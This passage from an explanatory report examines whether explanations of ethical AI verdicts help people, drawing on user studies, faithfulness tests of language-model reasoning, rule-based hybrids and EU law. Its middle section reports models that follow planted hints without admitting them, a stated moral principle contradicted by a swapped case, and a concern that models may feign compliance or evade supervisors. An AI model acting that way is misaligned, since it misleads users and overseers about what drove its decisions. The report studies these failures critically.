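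The predicates in ethical rules nearly always have familiar names, such as *claim* and *exploitEmotions*, so people probably find these rules easier to read than the same rules written with symbols. But while a program uses "mother" in its ordinary sense, it may not use "claim" that way. The shop agent's trainer recorded a claim for one answer about a "healthy way to remove hair" and none for another with the same wording. An employee who relied on the word's ordinary meaning would feel that she understood the rule but would predict the wrong verdict for one of the two answers.

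The layout of the rules matters too. Muggleton and colleagues review an experiment in which people used decision tables faster, more accurately and more confidently than the other formats tested. In another experiment, people described a class of cases about three times as accurately from a decision set as from a decision list. Each rule in a decision set can be read alone, while a rule in a decision list applies only if no earlier rule does. Similarly, someone reading a default rule with many exceptions has to check every exception before relying on the conclusion.

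### When a learned rule makes people worse

A correct rule can also lower people's performance. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect of a learned theory as a difference between two average accuracies:

effect = A(explanation) − A(examples)

A(explanation) is people's average accuracy on new cases after they study an explanation of the theory, and A(examples) is their average accuracy after they study only the examples the program learned the theory from. The theory is beneficial if A(explanation) is higher than A(examples) and harmful if it is lower.

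Ai and colleagues first tried this with noughts and crosses. They tested undergraduates, middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the researchers thought the information overwhelmed the pupils. The researchers therefore disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, with the same winning positions.

Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered another 15 questions. During training, both groups found out which moves were right, but only one group also saw explanations, in words and pictures, of rules that an ILP program had learned. Of 90 online workers, the researchers analysed 58 whose first scores were middling, with 29 in each group. The results depended on how many moves the player needed to win:

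| Position | The learned rule, roughly | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Get two open pairs while the opponent has none | Better than examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, which the opponent must block, then reach the two-move position | Worse (p = 0.005) |

A pair here is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

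Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and makes the task easier than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, because anyone can see a line that needs one more mark. The three-move rule is too long to learn, so people remember part of it and play worse than they would have using their own judgment.

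They measure a rule's length by the number of programs of that length a learner might have to consider. This game has four templates for clauses, two basic predicates and at most two conditions in a clause, so there are up to 4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ programs with n clauses. In written descriptions of their strategies, the online workers rarely covered more than two clauses of the three-move rule, and a small group of students rarely covered more than four. That gives limits of 32² = 1,024 programs for the workers and 32⁴, about a million, for the students. The full three-move rule has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion programs.

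The evidence for the harm is more convincing than the evidence for the theory about it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same participants whose results the limits were supposed to predict. They also treated the lack of a significant benefit for one-move positions as confirmation that the rule gives none, but 58 people are too few to rule out a small benefit. We can learn very little from the student sample, because only nine students remained in the main comparison and only two of them received no explanations.

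Clause counts from game strategies don't carry over directly to ethical rules, because a player has to imagine future moves, while a reader of an ethical rule usually only has to check some facts. Still, the principle for the Andersons' care robot has ten clauses, and a nurse who read them all might not predict the robot's behaviour better than one who had watched it for a week. Showing her only the clause that decided a case would give her less to read, but it would hide ties and gaps that she could find only by comparing clauses. The shop's certificate rule, by contrast, is short enough for anyone to learn, but an employee who can already see that a health claim has no evidence may gain as little from it as the players gained from the one-move rule.

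### Wrong advice about insulin

Unlike the learned rules in a game, an ethical agent will sometimes be wrong, and its users have to notice. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested this with an imaginary system that advised people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The participants were healthy Dutch adults imagining they had the disease. One group saw rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another saw two examples: a similar past situation where the same advice had proved correct, and a different one where the alternative had. The third group saw only the advice.

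The first experiment, with 45 people, measured understanding. After 18 practice cases, participants read 30 new ones, predicted the system's advice and picked which of three factors had decided it. People who had seen rules were clearly better at picking the factor, but neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to how well people predicted the advice.

Compared with people given no explanation, those who had seen rules also believed they understood the system better. But across all participants, how well people thought they understood the system had practically no correlation with how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Asking users whether an explanation was clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understood it.

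In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the system used some wrong thresholds. For example, the correct rule called for more insulin above 26 °C, but the system applied it only above 31 °C, so it would overlook the heat on a 29 °C day. A rule-based explanation could accurately state the system's threshold of 31 °C, but only someone who had learned that the threshold should be lower could recognise the error. Participants had a chance to learn this during practice, when they found out after each decision whether they had been right.

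The system was right two thirds of the time. In the 30 test cases, people who saw rules or examples followed its advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong.

The evidence for this is stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049). The result for rules only just reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from an analysis that excludes one person in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Excluding this person changed the outcome of the overall test. The experiment also didn't find better decisions, but this is weak evidence that there was no improvement, because an experiment with about 15 people in each group is likely to detect a difference only if it is roughly as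 large as the usual spread of scores within a group.

Another drawback of the persuasion measure is that it counts all the advice people followed, right or wrong. If 20 of the 30 pieces of advice are right, a person who follows exactly those 20 has judged perfectly, and a person who follows ten right and ten wrong pieces has judged badly, but both get the same persuasion score. Counting correct decisions distinguishes the two, but it doesn't show whether someone's mistakes came from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice.

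People also had little idea how reliable the system was. In the first experiment, where it was always right but nobody told them, they estimated its accuracy at 75 per cent on average. In the second, where they had seen it fail in a third of the practice cases, they again estimated 75 per cent. Dyoub and colleagues worry mainly about users who trust a machine too little, and they cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where by their account an operator ignored a recommended shutdown. The insulin experiment suggests that designers also have to worry about users who trust a machine too much.

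Several participants said afterwards that they wanted to know why a rule held. The system could tell them that heat required more insulin, but not why. The shop agent likewise could not tell an employee why claims need certificates.

### Robots that state their values

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, in which psychologists tested whether justifications repair people's trust in a robot. They studied conflicts between norms, where a robot must violate one norm to obey another and will annoy somebody whichever it chooses. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the robot's reason for acting, from a justification, which also identifies the norms and values that the action upheld.

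Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval of the robot more than explanations did, and did more to restore its perceived trustworthiness. This held even for people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers interpret this to mean that people can blame a robot for a particular action while respecting its general ability to make decisions.

The shop agent's line about a missing certificate is only an explanation in this sense, because it mentions no value. GenEth comes closer to justification, since each of its clauses is about duties. A care robot would name both the value it upheld and the one it set back if it said that it had warned a patient to prevent harm and that the warning slightly reduced his autonomy. The experiments suggest that a patient who disagreed with the warning would still think better of the robot for naming both values.

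It is harder to say whether people should think better of a robot that justifies its decisions. Naming the values behind a decision gives some evidence of competence, since a robot that can identify the relevant duty is probably more reliable than one that cannot. But a manufacturer could also attach a sentence about preventing harm to every action, including the bad ones, and nothing in the results suggests that people would not be misled. The experiments measured how much people blamed and trusted the robot. They are the best evidence here that people care about the difference between an explanation and a justification, but they don't show that a justification helps anyone detect a bad decision.

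### Advice that persuades in both directions

An experiment with a chatbot shows why persuasiveness is a poor guide to whether a reason is good. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, they varied the wording of the question but not its meaning, and the chatbot argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then tested whether this advice affected people's judgments. According to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary from the Bavarian research institute bidt, 767 people took part.

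The advice influenced participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. The same chatbot produced arguments for both answers to the dilemma, so if either answer is right, the opposite advice pushed some participants away from it.

A rule-based agent with only one answer set would avoid part of this problem, because rewording a question would not change its verdict unless the recorded facts changed. But Krügel and colleagues found that advice influences people, and an agent with a bad rule would influence all of them in the same wrong direction. Users who compare inconsistent answers at least have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

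Other researchers have asked people to rate moral reasoning directly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's language models with ordinary people and with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those written by other participants. When 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, they judged GPT-4o's advice to be more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

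GPT-4o arguably passed something close to Moor's test, which requires justifications as persuasive as a good human decision-maker's. But "correct" in these ratings means only that the raters thought the advice was correct, and the researchers had no independent answer to compare it with. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Scientific American, urged caution about such findings because the columnist's questions are so difficult. The ratings also don't show whether the model's written reasons match what it computed.

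Style may account for some of the effect. The Psychologist describes a similar study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, in which 286 people read ten pairs of moral evaluations, each with one by a person and one by an AI. They tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the language of the answers and notes that undergraduates wrote the human ones. Undergraduates are much easier to outperform than Appiah, but fluent prose could help a model against either.

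If style does have this effect, a shop could easily exploit it by having a language model rewrite "no verified certificate" as a warm paragraph about honesty and respect for customers. Employees would probably rate the new explanation more highly, even though the rule, the facts and the verdict would be the same.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a learned ethical rule's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. The chemistry and game experiments used correct rules. The insulin system made mistakes, but they were medical. The experiments with moral content measured blame, trust, influence or approval.

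Researchers could run the missing experiment with the shop agent. They would need a set of chats in which its verdict is right, such as one where it condemns an unsupported claim about slimming. They would also need wrong verdicts from several sources:

- The rule is too broad, and the agent condemns the perfume advertisement.
- The translation is wrong, and the agent treats a joke as a health claim.
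- A fact is missing, because a clerk never entered an employee's certificate.
- The rules have a gap, and the agent approves an answer that terrifies a customer with true statistics.

The researchers would randomly divide people into four groups. One would see only the verdicts, another would also see the printed reasons, a third would see the full rules, and a fourth would see the rules and the cases the program learned them from. Everyone would decide whether to accept each verdict. To measure understanding separately, the researchers would ask people to predict the agent's verdicts on new chats.

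The important scores are the share of right verdicts that people accept and the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that half of the verdicts are wrong:

| What people see | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| An explanation that only persuades | 90% | 70% | 60% |
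| An explanation that helps people judge | 80% | 30% | 75% |

In the second row, people accept more verdicts, whether right or wrong. This explanation would do well in a survey of trust, but people's decisions are no better than with no explanation. The insulin results look more like this row than the third, but the groups were too small to be sure.

The hardest part would be deciding which verdicts are wrong. The insulin researchers could consult their own correct rules, but no such list exists for sales talk. Experimenters could adopt the Andersons' solution and use only cases on which a panel agrees, provided that the panel judged the chats without seeing the agent's rules or verdicts. The panel should include customers and employees as well as ethicists. We would then learn nothing about disputed cases, but an agent that misleads people on the agreed ones is unlikely to help them with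 the others.

The researchers should also report the results separately for each kind of mistake. A printed reason ought to help most when the reader knows a fact that the program lacks. An employee who holds the certificate will spot the mistake immediately on reading "no verified certificate", but a customer can't. The overly broad rule is harder to catch from a printed reason, because "it makes a claim without a certificate" is true of the perfume advertisement. People would have to ask whether perfume needs a certificate. The training cases might prompt them to ask, since all of those cases are about losing weight or removing hair.

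A follow-up experiment should make the agent's mistakes much rarer. People who find an error in every second verdict will keep looking for more, but an employee whose agent has been right 50 times in a row may stop reading the reasons.

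## Experiments on language models: written reasons and added rules

When the shop agent prints "no verified certificate", the missing certificate is one of the conditions its program checked to reach the verdict. A language model such as ChatGPT has no such list of conditions. It produces both its verdict and its reasons by using billions of numerical settings to calculate which piece of text should come next. If someone asked it about the slimming product, it might write that the answer is unethical because the health claim lacks evidence. This is a good reason, but the model could have written the same sentence even if its verdict had depended on how the user worded the question.

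Many recent models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps can affect the verdict because each new piece of text depends on the text before it. But other influences can affect the verdict without appearing in the steps, so researchers have to test whether the written reasons are faithful.

### Planting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models changed their answers in response to the cues but never mentioned them in their written explanations.

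Later researchers turned this into a standard test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

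Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions on academic subjects and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

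These rates come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a second method, which first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave quite different results:

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
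|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

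The results for the professor's opinion show why the methods disagree. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the opinion, but Claude classified only about half as relying on it. A model can mention the opinion, work through the question as if it had ignored it, and still arrive at the professor's answer. Someone reading that explanation would not learn that the opinion had changed the model's answer.

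The figures also depend on the wording of the hints. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since almost any change in wording can alter a model's output. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which worked in only about 11 per cent of runs. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would show how many answers change without a hint. The test is good evidence that models often leave out what influenced them, but it doesn't give a stable failure rate for any model.

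A customer would usually see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. With a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of a hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93 per cent and zero. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that a final answer hardly ever acknowledges a hint that the chain of thought leaves out. Young thinks that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but they may just be writing short answers.

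### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still report part of the real reasoning, since a short text cannot describe everything that happens in a very large computation. They tested three small models, whose chains of thought failed the hint test at least 80 per cent of the time, and then applied other tests to the failures. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Another trained the model to forget a single step. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the failures they could test by this second method contained a step that affected the answer.

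Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned him rose to nearly 90 per cent for Google's gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. Generating more explanations hardly helped when the hint was in the question's attached data.

An explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, and this applies to logic programs too. The tool s(CASP) gave only one of two grounds for ruling out Peter's laser surgery, and its explanation was still correct. But the hint test includes only cases where adding the hint changed the answer. An explanation that omits the hint therefore probably omits what made the difference, which is what a person disputing the verdict most needs to know. That person also normally gets only one explanation, so it doesn't help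 much that the sixteenth might have been better.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a test that is closer to what a regulator would want. If an explanation reports how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. If A is the predictors' accuracy, the score is:

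gain = (A(with) − A(without)) / (1 − A(without))

The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If predictors go from 70 per cent right to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers.

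This is good evidence that written reasons are informative about a model's behaviour. But at least 63 per cent of the predictors' errors remained, whereas someone with the shop agent's full rules and the recorded facts of a new case could predict its verdict every time.

Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, and the stated principle fitted only the first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

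The first explanation gives a respectable moral principle, so nobody could have found this fault without the second case. Mayne and colleagues found little sign across all the dilemmas and other tasks that models were systematically hiding social bias, so this case doesn't show that they usually do. But a person who lost out in such a decision would have received a reason that hid what seems to have decided it.

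### Moral language and moral grounds

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied how mature the moral explanations of language models sound. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. They asked the models to answer directly, then to reason step by step, and then to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned each of the more than 600 responses to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to universal ethical principles.

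The judges put 86 per cent of the responses at the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people. The type of prompt made no significant difference, and even the smallest model scored above 5 on average. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without the development that normally underlies such language.

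The scores show how the models write, but they are weak evidence about what produces that writing. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that developers reward models for the kind of language that Kohlberg's top stages describe, so the high scores may result from training. The judges had similar training. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the percentages for the six stages imply an average of 5.12, but the models' individual averages come to about 5.4.

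The most relevant finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted lower stages. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, although the stages of reasons and choices were generally associated across all the models (0.61, where 1 is perfect). But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. A person at any stage can decide to steal a drug for a dying spouse, for different reasons, so it is unclear how a choice alone can belong to a low stage. The dilemma with the men and women is more convincing, because we can compare two choices directly with the principle in the explanation.

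*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with people's. This fills a gap in the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, in which the ethicists only chose actions. The study used 500 short moral cases from an existing collection. Three people judged each case, and for three of the five types of case they also picked their reasons from a list, which often included duties adapted from Ross. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

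The grounds differed much more. In one case, someone is asked whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies that he doesn't have to, because he stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse. Two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). People also appealed to promise-keeping far more than the models did.

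The people themselves often disagreed about which duties were at stake. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the duties two people chose for the excuses overlapped by only 0.265 on average, and those chosen by a person and a model by 0.235. That difference is small, and the study had only five participants, all from a broadly similar Central European background. The toll booth example is clearer, because a driver who is told he must pay since stealing cars is wrong has not been told why he owes the toll. Even so, the comparison covers only stated grounds, and a model could state the same grounds as people without having used them.

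### The case for judging by performance

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older standards for artificial moral agents assumed transparent, rule-based programs and don't suit language models. A language model's decision is spread across billions of parameters, so there may be no tidy reason to find, and perhaps we should stop asking how the model reached its verdict. Programs like MedEthEx offer traceable reasons, but Brophy considers them too rigid for the exceptions and nuances of real life.

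Brophy proposes ten criteria based mainly on what a system does, including moral concordance (whether its behaviour matches widely accepted moral principles), sensitivity to context, and corrigibility (whether people can correct it). He asks only for partial transparency, meaning useful but incomplete insight into the model's reasoning. He treats justification as a matter of public performance. A model meets this standard if it consistently behaves well and gives reasons that people can understand and that have moral force, even if it produced those reasons after the decision. He illustrates the criteria with hypothetical scenarios involving a self-driving bus and offers ChatGPT-4o's responses as a demonstration.

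Brophy is right that a reason can justify a verdict without having caused it. If an opaque program flagged the slimming answer, for example, a pharmacist could give a reason that justified the flag even if it played no part in the program's decision. It would also be foolish to prefer a transparent program that often gave bad advice to an opaque one that rarely did.

But people use reasons to get a verdict changed as well as to decide whether to accept it, and a reason that played no part in the verdict won't help them change it. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures would also pass as a publicly acceptable reason if people saw only the first dilemma. A functional test can catch this problem if it checks whether the system keeps to its stated reasons when the facts change. Brophy moves toward such a check by demanding consistent values, although he acknowledges that several of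 his criteria are hard to measure.

He is also sceptical of using rules to govern a language model. He expects the model to learn to look compliant, or to find ways around a supervisor much simpler than itself. This worry is serious when rules are used to check a model's decisions, but it applies less directly when the rules determine the decisions.

### Adding rules to a learned system

A rule helps to decide the outcome if deleting it would change the system's behaviour, and an explanation that cites such a rule can be faithful. Otherwise, the rule only describes the behaviour, perhaps inaccurately.

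*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a system that labels a language model's uncertainty as low, medium or high, using signs such as how much its answers vary across repeated attempts. A rule then selects an action and a fixed sentence to explain it. If uncertainty is high, the system warns the user and recommends an expert. The rules determine the action, but the explanation covers only this last step and leaves out why the system rated the uncertainty as high. Atf and Lewis also link the warning to the virtues of justice and care, but their published rules contain no such concepts, so the link does not affect the warning.

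### From readers' comments to a verdict

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, give rules a larger role. They use a forum on the website Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers comment with a verdict and their reasons, and the top-voted comment normally settles the matter. Munir and colleagues replace this with a procedure in four steps:

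1. GPT-5.1 reads the comments on a story. For each comment, it records whether the person who posted the story caused harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised.
2. It also scores the quality of the comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and lack of bias.
3. These scores give each comment a weight. On harm and intent, the weight is (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias. On empathy and apology, it is (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias. A program called Z3 then finds the values of the four features that go against the least total weight.
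4. A fixed table turns the four values into a verdict. If there was no harm, the person is not at fault. If the harm was intentional, the person is at fault. If it was accidental, nobody is at fault provided that the person showed empathy or apologised, and otherwise everyone is.

Munir and colleagues use the logic solver Z3 but add no rules linking the four features, so the program can settle each one separately by adding up the weights on both sides. This is a weighted vote, which simple arithmetic could compute without a solver. They claim that one excellent comment with a weight of 50 would outweigh ten poor ones with a weight of 5 each, but both sides total 50, so the result would be a tie.

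The new procedure changed Reddit's verdict on 372 of 600 stories, or 62 per cent, mostly from "not at fault" to "at fault". The researchers had deliberately chosen stories that divided readers. When reviewers checked GPT-5.1's coding of 400 comments, they accepted it 81 per cent of the time. On 50 stories, the procedure's verdicts matched those of independent reviewers 86 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but Munir and colleagues don't report how often the same reviewers agreed with Reddit, so we can't tell how much the procedure improves on Reddit's verdicts.

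An explanation from this system could faithfully report the four values, the weights behind them and the line of the table that applied. It would not cover how GPT-5.1 turned a comment into those values and scores. This labelling problem is worse here than with the shop agent because the model also decides how much each person's opinion counts.

Even people who know the rules can give an explanation that sounds reasonable but is wrong. In the researchers' example, someone calls an autistic person a "creep" and slams the door, and the procedure changes the verdict to "at fault". The researchers attribute the new verdict to avoidable harm with too little empathy and repair. But their table gives that verdict only for intentional harm, regardless of whether the person shows empathy or apologizes. A lack of empathy could have led only to the verdict that everyone was at fault.

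### A robot that learns reasons from a judge

Lisa Dargasz's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds rules to a robot that learns by trial and reward. The robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might bump people off the bridge, and anyone in the water will drown unless the robot rescues them.

Suppose the robot ignores a drowning person because it has learned only to deliver packages. A moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that a person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot adds a default rule that links the presence of a person in the water to a duty to rescue. In the same way, it can learn that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them, and which duty comes first when it cannot fulfil both. Separate components then carry out the duties. A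 safety filter can block moves that would push someone, while a neural network can be trained to steer the robot to the person in the water.

In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the robot learned duties from feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also found it promising compared with a popular method that builds morality into the rewards, though the tests revealed limitations in both the design and the program. Another set of rules acted as the judge, so the tests show that the robot can learn reasons someone has already written down, much as ILED recovered the shop's certificate rule. The tests did not cover how it would cope with human judges who disagreed or changed their minds.

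These rules decide what the robot must do, so an explanation based on them can faithfully report why it abandoned the package. The explanation would not cover the neural network's choice of route. If the robot took a bad route and arrived too late to save the person from drowning, its stated reason for abandoning the package would still be correct, but the person's family would also want to know why it took that route.

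The order of the duties also needs a justification. Dargasz suggests that if a robot has learned to put rescue first and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, its action is arguably morally justifiable. Many people would reject this, especially since the person it pushed may drown too, but their disagreement is with the judge who taught the robot that order.

### Rules fitted to a car that already drives

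Veronese and colleagues began with a simulated car that had already learned to drive by reward. Its training put pedestrians' safety ahead of the passengers' safety and of reaching the destination. They recorded what the car did in many situations and translated the situations into facts, such as the direction and distance of a pedestrian. ILASP then searched about 300 possible rules for those that best fitted the car's choices. It found three:

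- Move fast towards the goal if it is more than one square away and there is a pedestrian more than two squares away in that direction.
- Move slowly towards the goal if it is less than two squares away and there is a pedestrian in that direction, but not on the car's own square.
- Move slowly towards the goal if it is more than two squares away and, at some distance in that direction, there is no pedestrian.

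Veronese and colleagues say that these rules reflect and explain the priority the car gives to pedestrians. The last rule doesn't support this, because as written it needs only one empty distance. It would apply even with a pedestrian on the next square, as long as a square further along was free.

The rules covered about 70 per cent of the examples. At this stage they only described how the car drove, and deleting them would not have changed its driving. An explanation based on them could therefore be wrong about any particular move, and a passenger would have no way to tell.

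The researchers then let the rules drive, adding a default slow move for situations in which no rule applied. They compared this second car with the original, using 1,000 random scenarios to test the rules:

| Average per run | Original car | Car driven by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |

Veronese and colleagues conclude that the second car performs better if we leave out the default move, which they associate with 79 per cent of its collisions with obstacles and 52 per cent of those with pedestrians. But a car has to do something when its rules don't determine a move. The difference in collisions with pedestrians is also too small to mean much. The collisions with obstacles matter more, because the original car had learned to avoid obstacles completely and none of the three rules mentions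 them.

Once the rules controlled the car, an explanation that cited them would be faithful, because they determined its moves. But it would explain only the second car. If the manufacturer sold the first car and supplied these rules as its explanation, a regulator would learn nothing about how that car avoids obstacles, and might approve a change to its training that made it start hitting them.

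## Law and the public record: what regulators ask and how explicit rules have fared

In 2020, Dyoub and colleagues cited a European right to explanation as part of the case for their ethical agents, while lawyers were still arguing about whether that right existed. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does. Rule-based agents can meet the requirements of that right more easily than most programs, but the law also requires several things that no program can provide in its output.

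### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

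Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that Article 15 covers only how a system works in general. On their reading, an applicant rejected by a bank could learn what kinds of data its program used but could not demand the reasons for her own rejection. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights of its own.

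Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest a decision. They also doubted that we can separate a system from its decisions so neatly. If a program always treats the same input the same way, anyone who fully understands the program can work out why it reached a particular result.

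When an agent has a single fixed rule, such as the certificate rule, anyone who knows the rule and the recorded facts already has the reason for the verdict. This is less true of a program with several answer sets, because its rules can leave the outcome open.

### Two credit scores in court

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final word on what EU law means. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the court had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. In that case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

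The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal, since SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An ethical agent could create the same gap. Suppose a software firm ran the agent as its own service, and an online marketplace suspended nearly every seller the agent flagged. The firm would have trouble arguing that the agent's verdicts were only advice.

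The CJEU's ruling on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from an operator's refusal to give a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk, but the score that Dun & Bradstreet later sent her suggested very good credit. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

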